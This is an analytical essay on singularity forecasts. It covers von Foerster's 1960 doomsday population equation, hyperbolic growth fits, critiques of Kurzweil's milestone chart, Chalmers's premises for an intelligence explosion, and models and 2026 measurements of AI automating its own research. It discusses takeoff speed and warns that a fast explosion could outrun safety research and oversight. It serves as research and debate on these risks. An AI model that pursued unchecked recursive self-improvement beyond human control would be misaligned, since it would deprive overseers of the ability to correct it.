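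The formula worked for longer than its critics expected. *Science* printed letters calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that actual population did not start to fall behind the formula's predictions until around 1993. In 1975, the mathematician James Serrin asked in the same journal whether doomsday was on target. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

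Umpleby's title was accurate, but the formula's central assumption, that more people means faster growth, had already failed. The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in comments relayed by UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The peak was a little over 2 per cent a year, well above the formula's 1.5 per cent, so population pulled ahead. By the late 1970s the actual rate was lower than the formula's and falling, while the formula's kept rising, but the early lead took another fifteen years or so to disappear. Until then, checking only the total population would not have revealed that the assumption had failed.

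That assumption failed because birth rates fell. As child mortality declined and women gained education and access to contraception, families in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall, who reviewed the paper for *Science* in October 2026, thinks the mathematics was sound. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he thinks the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws.

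Birchenall also tried the method from an earlier starting point. In his example, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the period when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, but he would have needed to know in advance which equation to use.

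Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, reports the objection that a human population cannot double in less than nine months. With the fitted exponent, the doubling time is about half the time left until doomsday, so from about May 2025 the formula required the population to double faster than that.

Most of those who marked the date in November 2026 thought that von Foerster and his co-authors had known this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, complained that Birchenall had overlooked the humour of von Foerster's paper and its real subject, how a population might regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social equivalent of a thermostat, that would hold the birth rate at replacement level. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population.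 The paper's subtitle is also conditional, since it says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the last two millennia. On this reading, the paper correctly argued that the trend had to end.

A conference in Vienna marked the day. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), the participants discussed whether a warning can help prevent what it describes, as warnings about the ozone layer did. The 1960 paper is a poor example, because the growth rate peaked within a few years of publication, too soon for the warning to have had much effect.

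### Refitting population and output

If growth is hyperbolic with an exponent near 1, the time left until the singularity is roughly one divided by the current growth rate. At 2 per cent, the rate of the early 1960s, that is fifty years. At today's rate of less than 1 per cent, it is more than a century, so the implied date is further away now than it was then.

Some later authors also fitted hyperbolic curves but got a different date. In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted world population, economic output and stock-market indices with power laws that reach infinity at a critical time. In some versions they added oscillations that speed up as that time approaches. The fits to population and output gave the same critical time, 2052, give or take ten years. Johansen and Sornette did not expect anything to become infinite. They knew that population growth had peaked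 around 1970, and they took the peak as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the date hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown could count as an approach to the critical time.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, dealt more carefully with uncertainty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks push it above or below its expected path, with lasting effects. He ran the model forward many times to get a distribution of dates at which output becomes infinite. This happened in nearly every run, and the median year was 2047.

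That date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, though Roodman used no data on computers. He treated the infinity as evidence that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. Collapse was another possibility, and a version of his model that included natural resources allowed for it. He also found that growth since the 1970s had been slower than the model would have predicted. Twelve thousand years of acceleration dominate the estimate, so it gives only modest weight to these fifty years of slower growth, although they are by far the best measured.

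The early figures are also weak because nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE. Economic historians estimate it largely by multiplying a guess about population by an income close to subsistence, so for most of the record, fitting a curve to output amounts to fitting one to population. Roodman and von Foerster therefore agree partly because they used similar numbers.

The acceleration may also never have been smooth. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that estimates from before the modern era are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. The same record might consist of long periods of roughly constant growth separated by a few jumps, most importantly the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson fitted a model of this kind in 2000, with separate exponential phases for hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the last. If another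 phase followed the pattern, the economy would double in days. However, Hanson's curve stays finite and gives no definite date for such a phase.

Recent work on population gives some support to Garfinkel, because the hyperbola fits three or four unusual centuries much better than it fits human history as a whole. The physicist Victor Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* re-examined the hyperbolic pattern with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, and it sped up again around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that von Foerster's formula fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. For the year 1, the formula gives only about 95 million people, well below most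 modern estimates.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Yakovenko argues that the acceleration has run into a physical limit, the human lifespan, and projects that population will peak around 2030, or possibly a decade or two later. Roodman began with much the same history, but his model projects an explosion. Yakovenko's date also needs caution, because the United Nations expects population growth to continue until late in the century.

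### Kurzweil's milestone chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for accelerating change is a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. It runs from billions of years ago to the personal computer, and includes the first living cells and the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps between events of billions of years at one end and about a decade at the other.

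*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Kurzweil uses this pattern to extend his law of accelerating returns from microchips to the history of the universe. But the events are very different in kind, and someone had to choose them. The chart counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone but the computer and the personal computer as two. A biologist could easily add a dozen events from the half-billion years since the first animals, which would shorten the gaps in the distant past.

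Whatever the true pace of change, logarithmic axes can also produce a straight line simply because historians list fewer events per century the further back they look. Suppose they list about as many notable events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before them, and about as many again from the nine thousand before that. The gap between events is then proportional to how long before the historian's time they happened, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gaps shrink to zero when the historian is writing.

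Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the same criticism in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He pointed out that the chart measures time backwards from the present, so someone who drew it at any earlier date would also have found the curve about to shoot upwards. A calculation illustrates his point. If each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, all the future gaps add up to the length of the most recent one. With final milestones in 1950 and 1990, the singularity comes in 2030. A writer in 1850 who chose 1770 and 1810 as the final milestones would have expected it that same year.

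Some real forecasts give dates well beyond the forecaster's own time. Fisher and Severini describe the historian Henry Adams, who derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date more than a century away that has now passed.

Kurzweil had dealt with part of this criticism in his 2005 book. To show that he had not picked events to suit his theory, he plotted fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in detail but follow the same overall trend. This is a good answer to the charge of personal bias but not to Kelly's objection, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and would all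 remember recent events in more detail. They had also read many of the same textbooks, so the lists are less independent than their number suggests.

In a 2018 reanalysis, Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies long-term social change, removed one of the problems. He used calendar dates to calculate the rate at which milestones occurred, then estimated the singularity's date from the fit. A hyperbola matched Kurzweil's series almost perfectly, with a singularity around 2029. A separate series by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Korotayev stressed how similar both curves were to von Foerster's.

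Korotayev left the date free, so the choice of axes cannot explain his result, but the choice of events still can. In a series whose gaps shrink by a steady factor, the singularity always comes soon after the last milestone, as in the example with 1950 and 1990, and both lists end in the late twentieth century. Korotayev interpreted the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of global change would begin to slow, as population growth had done, rather than explode. His date matches the year Kurzweil forecast for human-level AI, but he expected a different future after it.

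Theodore Modis, a physicist who applies logistic curves to forecasting, had reached a similar conclusion from data that Kurzweil also used. In 2002, he combined thirteen sets of milestones into 28 major turning points. He assumed that they were equally important and that an event's importance equals the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger change. Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic to the resulting series and preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change was at its peak and would soon decline.

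The two curves imply different dates for later milestones, so Modis could compare them with events. In a 2022 paper, he reported that under the exponential trend, five new turning points as important as the earlier ones should have occurred by then, but he had seen none. His logistic curve puts the next two around 2033 and 2078. The comparison is fairer than most in this debate because the forecast came first. But Modis also decided which events counted. Someone else might include the smartphone, gene editing or the neural networks behind today's AI, and the importance of an event often becomes clear only decades later. His count is therefore evidence against Kurzweil's milestone trend only as far as we trust Modis's judgement of recent history more than Kurzweil's.

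### Economic tests

Economic statistics avoid most of these problems, because government agencies compile them every year by published rules. The economist William Nordhaus used them in his 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defined the singularity as a point beyond which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, and worked out what the statistics should show if the economy were approaching it.

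His tests depend on how easily information technology can replace other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people respond by buying three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more on it, and the fast-improving sector takes a growing share of the economy, which acceleration requires. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending on computing falls by a quarter. The sector's share of the economy then shrinks as it improves, and slow-moving activities such as housing or care for the elderly determine the overall growth rate.

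The same logic applies to production. If computers and software can readily replace workers, owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income, capital should accumulate faster than output, and productivity growth should accelerate. The main result, according to a magazine summary posted by C C (2018), *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, was that productivity had long been weak, although greater automation should have raised its growth. Most of Nordhaus's other tests were negative too. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that it would take about a century to reach his threshold. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

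Nordhaus's method is the best of those in this section because he said in advance what would count as evidence and others can repeat the tests with new data. It is better at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity than a sudden one. His figures end before the current generation of AI, and if machines became able to replace workers across most of the economy within a few years, the earlier trends would have given little warning.

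The Australian economist John Quiggin has been a sceptic since Kurzweil's book came out. Writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he complained that the book had "a high nonsense to signal ratio" and said he was unimpressed by what biotechnology had produced over several decades. Kurzweil's argument depends on biotechnology and nanotechnology accelerating as well as computing. Quiggin saw little need to change his assessment when he reposted a review of the book as John Q (2012), in *Singularity review repost*. In October 2026 he published *The Singularity has been postponed*.

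Growth economists have also provided the most serious case for the other side. In 1993, Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola. More people produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at no extra cost, so technology improves faster in a larger population. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who produced more ideas. In Kremer's model, this makes the growth rate of population proportional to its size, as von Foerster had assumed.

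Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If he was right, regions that began with more people should have developed better technology. By about 1500, when European voyages reconnected the regions, Eurasia and Africa had the best technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, as he expected. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The test has only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the animals and plants available for farming, but it does not depend on fitting a curve to estimates of ancient population.

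This explanation also accounts for the failure of the 1960 forecast. Ideas created wealth, wealth supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra wealth no longer produced extra thinkers. Machines that could do research would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, works through cases of this kind and shows that, under some assumptions, full automation of research makes output infinite in finite time.

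On this view, growth has slowed for sixty years because people stopped supplying the feedback, which is little evidence about whether machines could supply it. The past hyperbola doesn't give a date either, since the loop would restart whenever suitable machines arrived. Aghion and his colleagues also describe how a few essential tasks could prevent an explosion. If those tasks remain hard to automate or speed up, they limit overall growth, however fast everything else improves. For example, a laboratory with unlimited machine researchers would still have to wait for its slowest experiment.

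## Whether human-level machines would lead quickly to far greater intelligence

Machines that could do research would restart the loop in which ideas produce the means of finding more ideas, but each round would not necessarily be larger or quicker than the last. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Some writers expect the same transition to take months, and others expect progress to slow before it gets very far. They disagree mainly about how much a gain in machine intelligence adds to the ability to produce the next gain.

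### The step missing from Good's argument

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. His reasoning works for one round. If people built the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. But Good's argument does not show that this successor would be a better designer than the machine that made it, by enough to produce another worthwhile gain, which is necessary for the sequence to continue.

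Good (1962) had sketched the process three years earlier, with rough costs. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build the equivalent of a baby Newton or better. After some schooling, including lessons in how it was built, this machine could start designing a bigger successor that made much better use of resources. Good was assuming that the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the gap between a lizard and a person. If so, machines would pass through the human range quickly, but they wouldn't necessarily keep up that pace beyond Newton.

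### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that critics could see which one they were rejecting. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

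| Premise | Claim | Main support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI before long | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and the brain is a physical system that engineers could emulate | The brain depends on something that no artificial system can copy |
| Extension | AI will lead to AI+ soon after | Builders can usually improve a method such as machine learning | Human intelligence is at a limit, or at the limit of what people can build |
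| Amplification | AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after | More intelligent designers produce proportionately better designers | Returns diminish, or intelligence and design ability come apart |

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. Defeaters are events that stop people or machines from using abilities they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He considers unwillingness and active prevention the most likely defeaters. When he raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

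In David Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to far greater intelligence, "before long" means within centuries, and each "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. His conclusion could therefore be true even if Kurzweil's dates were wrong by several decades.

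The extension premise depends on how the first human-level AI is built. Copying a brain more accurately does not produce a cleverer brain, so emulation alone would not lead to AI+. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh called this step unjustified, because learning algorithms often stop improving however much they are adjusted. Progress in the decade since supports Chalmers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. However, human researchers did most of that work, using steadily more computing power.

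Amplification is the hardest premise to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

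As historical evidence for proportionality, Chalmers argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also noted that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and the example does little to show that proportionality would hold over dozens of generations.

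Chalmers has a better answer to people who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. His argument for an intelligence explosion needs only some ability, such as programming, that machines can use to build machines with more of it, and a link between that ability and others we care about. But the link might be weak, so that programming ability could grow enormously while the ability to cure diseases or win wars improved only a little. Extinction risk planners would then face a much smaller problem than the word "explosion" suggests.

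### Sixteen years or eighteen months

Even if all three premises are true, they don't determine how long the transition would take. Forty-nine generations would take 98 years at two years each, or about four years at one month each.

Kurzweil's sixteen years come from his price curve rather than from an estimate of this kind. They are the time the curve takes to rise from one human brain's computing power to his much larger threshold. The curve does not bend at 2029, as if the arrival of machine researchers did not speed up research. He also expects people to merge with their machines during those years, so that everyone keeps up. Chalmers doubted that enhanced brains could keep up for long, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose its own limits. He thought that enhancing brains would at best be the opening stage of an intelligence explosion.

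The philosopher Nick Bostrom envisioned a much shorter gap in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In one of his models, as Thorstad reports it, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The time between human-level machines and superintelligence affects a plan as much as the date when human-level machines arrive. Suppose a programme of safety research needs five years of experiments on human-level machines. If those machines arrive in 2035 and superintelligence follows sixteen years later, researchers can wait for the machines and finish with a decade to spare. If the machines arrive in 2045 and superintelligence follows in 2046, researchers would not have time to complete the programme. They would have to do substitute research on weaker systems beforehand, even though human-level machines arrived ten years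 later. Anyone who accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machines but expects a shorter gap than his sixteen years therefore has more reason to hurry than he does.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons why a short gap between human-level machines and far more intelligent ones would be dangerous. Capabilities might advance faster than safety research or governments' ability to respond. Larger jumps between one system and the next would leave fewer chances to learn from systems that cause moderate harm. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an overwhelming lead, and one badly designed system could corrupt all its successors.

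### A model of the feedback

In the simplest model, research makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought apply this model to software alone, asking what would happen if AI systems could do research as well as people and the number of chips stayed the same.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, C the computing power devoted to research, and L the amount of research labour that the AI systems supply. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work, so L = CA. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, efficiency then improves at the rate

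dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With C fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^0.7, or 1.62, and the greater difficulty of new ideas multiplies it by 2^−0.5, or 0.71. Together these effects raise the growth rate by 15 per cent, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.9 instead, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent and the next doubling takes longer.

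The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make a gain of about a thousandfold.

| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | Growth | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows sharply | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0.8 | Slows | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | Steady | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Speeds up | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
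| 1.5 | Speeds up sharply | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

A thousandfold gain could take three years or seventy-five, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well for AI research. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 is well within the likely error of any estimate, but it cuts the time from twenty years to less than six.

Like the hyperbolic formulas for population, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is above 1. With an exponent of 1.2, that happens after 7.7 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this to the assumption that improvement is continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. A finite number of rounds, each producing a finite gain, can't add up to infinity. Efficiency can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds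 get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how machine researchers could speed up their own progress. If they take two years to double the speed of computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In practice, the doubling times would stop shrinking. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

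The Forethought paper therefore considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over research from people, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. There would be no singularity in the mathematical sense, but the exponential phase could still be too fast for anyone to manage. If machines merely made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

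### Objections and replies

Walsh and Thorstad both object to the claim that human-level AI would lead quickly to far greater intelligence. They are unusual among sceptics because neither relies on the claim that human-level AI is impossible. Walsh, writing in 2016, expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, and Thorstad was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence.

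#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, because the easy discoveries, like the easy fish, go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Walsh cites a version of the same objection, Allen's "complexity brake".

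The model already uses β to account for ideas getting harder to find, so the question is whether machines would add research effort faster than the difficulty grew. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that they might. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 although their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed about eighteen times the research effort. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. If the industry could have turned even a small part of that gain into additional researchers, their number would have grown faster than the problems got harder. Unlike the chips of those years, better AI might be able to do the research itself.

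The comparison shows that falling research productivity cannot settle the question, though it doesn't show that AI software will behave as chips did. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the economic literature. In industries from farming to semiconductors, and in studies of AI software, progress doesn't sustain itself when the number of researchers stays fixed. The case for acceleration depends entirely on an additional feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research.

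The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the same reply for the economy as a whole. They found that growth could be hyperbolic even if doubling the inputs that people can accumulate, such as machines, raised output by just 60 per cent (an exponent of 0.68). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result needs "a few mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of new knowledge fully makes up for the diminishing returns.

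#### One slow step can hold up the rest

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the software argument. Thorstad points out that if programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research. Machines might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, and companies might run short of useful data or of chips for training and experiments.

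Davidson and colleagues assume that the number of chips stays fixed, so progress in their scenario doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. But this assumption worsens the shortage of chips for experiments, because the number of machine researchers grows as the software improves, and they all have to share the same chips. If an idea about training can be tested only by training a large model, a million researchers may get little more done than a thousand. Smaller experiments and more efficient training would ease the shortage, though nobody knows by how much.

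Still, a bottleneck that rules out an explosion can allow a very large speed-up. Thorstad's example caps the gain at tenfold, which would give a decade of progress every year. His argument is effective against predictions of growth through many orders of magnitude, but it is much less reassuring for a planner worried about new capabilities arriving ten times faster.

#### Speed is not intelligence

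Walsh argues that faster hardware is not enough, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to inferring intelligence from processing speed, but it has less force once a machine can already do a researcher's job, because speeding up a competent researcher a hundredfold produces more research. Chalmers similarly argues that a small increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would bring at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

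Thorstad adds that the gains from more computing power have been disappointing. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. But this finding depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, whatever the starting point. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Walsh and Chalmers both acknowledge that a change of scale can turn one kind of growth into the other.

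Thorstad can fairly reply that defenders must then say which scale matters for designing AI. Davidson and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring efficiency, which has a natural unit, the computing power needed for a task. Their model therefore describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, but leaves open whether that labour would also become more intelligent.

#### Being good at a task is different from getting better at it

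Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. He wrote that using deep learning to recognise speech had transformed speech recognition but had not improved deep learning itself. People find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners, and measured human intelligence rose only slowly over the last century.

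The distinction is sound, but his example is out of date. Companies now use AI systems to write code for new ones, and researchers have used AI to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. AI can therefore do part of the work of improving AI, but it is still unclear how much of that work it can take over, including the parts that depend on judgement.

Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special tipping point. The feedback model supports his doubt, because its threshold is a strength of feedback, not a level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another when the number is above 1. This could happen while machines are still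 worse than people at many things, or it could still not have happened long after they have overtaken us. So even if Kurzweil is right that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, an intelligence explosion need not start then.

#### Limits and the burden of proof

Both sceptics appeal to limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and Walsh argues that some problems remain out of reach however fast the computer. If a computer can find the shortest tour of 20 cities by checking every route, one a thousand times faster could handle only two more cities in the same time. Walsh admits that programs often find good answers without checking every possibility. We also can't conclude much from a limit unless we know where it is. There is no obvious reason why evolution should have stopped close to the highest possible intelligence, and Chalmers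 thinks it would be surprising if it had.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that growth through several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, so its defenders need many excellent reasons to expect it. Until they supply them, he thinks we should give the hypothesis a low probability. That is reasonable for the strong hypothesis he defines, in which machines become far more intelligent than people and control human destiny. But a planner may also care about weaker possibilities that don't require such strong assumptions, such as a tenfold speed-up that lasts three years.

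### Measurements of AI research in 2026

Until recently, nobody could test any of this, because AI contributed little to AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

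These findings are consistent with each other. If 26 per cent of the work took no human time, staff who put all their effort into the remaining 74 per cent would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling their speed would require machines to take over half the work without causing new delays elsewhere. The index is better evidence of rapid automation than of acceleration. A company that sells the models also has an interest in rating them highly.

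Cunningham and colleagues treat automation and acceleration as separate questions. In their terms, AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing power. They reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because full automation could still lead to slower and slower growth if ideas became hard enough to find.

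Their test adds up the feedback effects in percentages. Suppose that, for a fixed group of researchers, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent, which adds 0.5 × 0.8, or another 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.8 per cent effect of capability rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and growth would speed up.

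These numbers are only an illustration. For their actual estimate, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reported gains in engineers' productivity suggested about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Over ten points, research productivity would multiply by about 4 at 15 per cent per point and by about 2.4 at 9 per cent. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" but appeared to be growing stronger.

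The estimate is useful mainly because it shows what would change the conclusion, but it is very rough. Engineers may misjudge how much the tools help them, and writing code faster is only part of doing better research. In a July note from METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists' co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

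A better estimate for a single year would not settle the question either, because the strength of the feedback can change. It might pass the threshold as AI systems take on more kinds of research, then fall below it again when chips or data run short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that whether growth explodes depends on how the feedback behaves over the whole course of development, and that measurements cover only the part that has already happened.

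The overall speed of progress is not a reliable sign of whether AI improvements are amplifying one another. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, this amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without it, for instance because companies are buying more chips. The absence of a doubling at Anthropic is therefore evidence against a strong effect so far, but only weak evidence about the next few years.

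Forecasts of when machines will automate research also leave open how much faster progress would become. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper had AI automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Even if those proved correct, the effect on the pace of progress would depend on how much each project contributed and how long its experiments took.

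AI companies have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the strength of the feedback directly instead of inferring it from what engineers say about their own productivity.

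## How accurate dated predictions have been, and what forecasters say now

Nobody has measured the feedback in AI research well enough to calculate a date from it, so planners mostly have to rely on forecasters' judgement. People have been predicting dates for human-level machines since 1950, and most of the dates that have passed were too early.

Turing made one of the first of these forecasts, predicting that by about 2000 a computer would be able to fool 30 per cent of questioners in a five-minute conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which he expected in the twentieth century, still hasn't been built. Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Kurzweil used, first expected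 computers to match people within 22 years, by 2010, and later postponed the date by 30 years, to 2040.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still found it plausible that people would create or become superhuman minds "in the fairly near future", but he gave the talk to explore what might follow if they did not.

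### A database of 95 predictions

We can't learn much about the accuracy of AI predictions from a handful of famous ones, because people may remember them for being wrong. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

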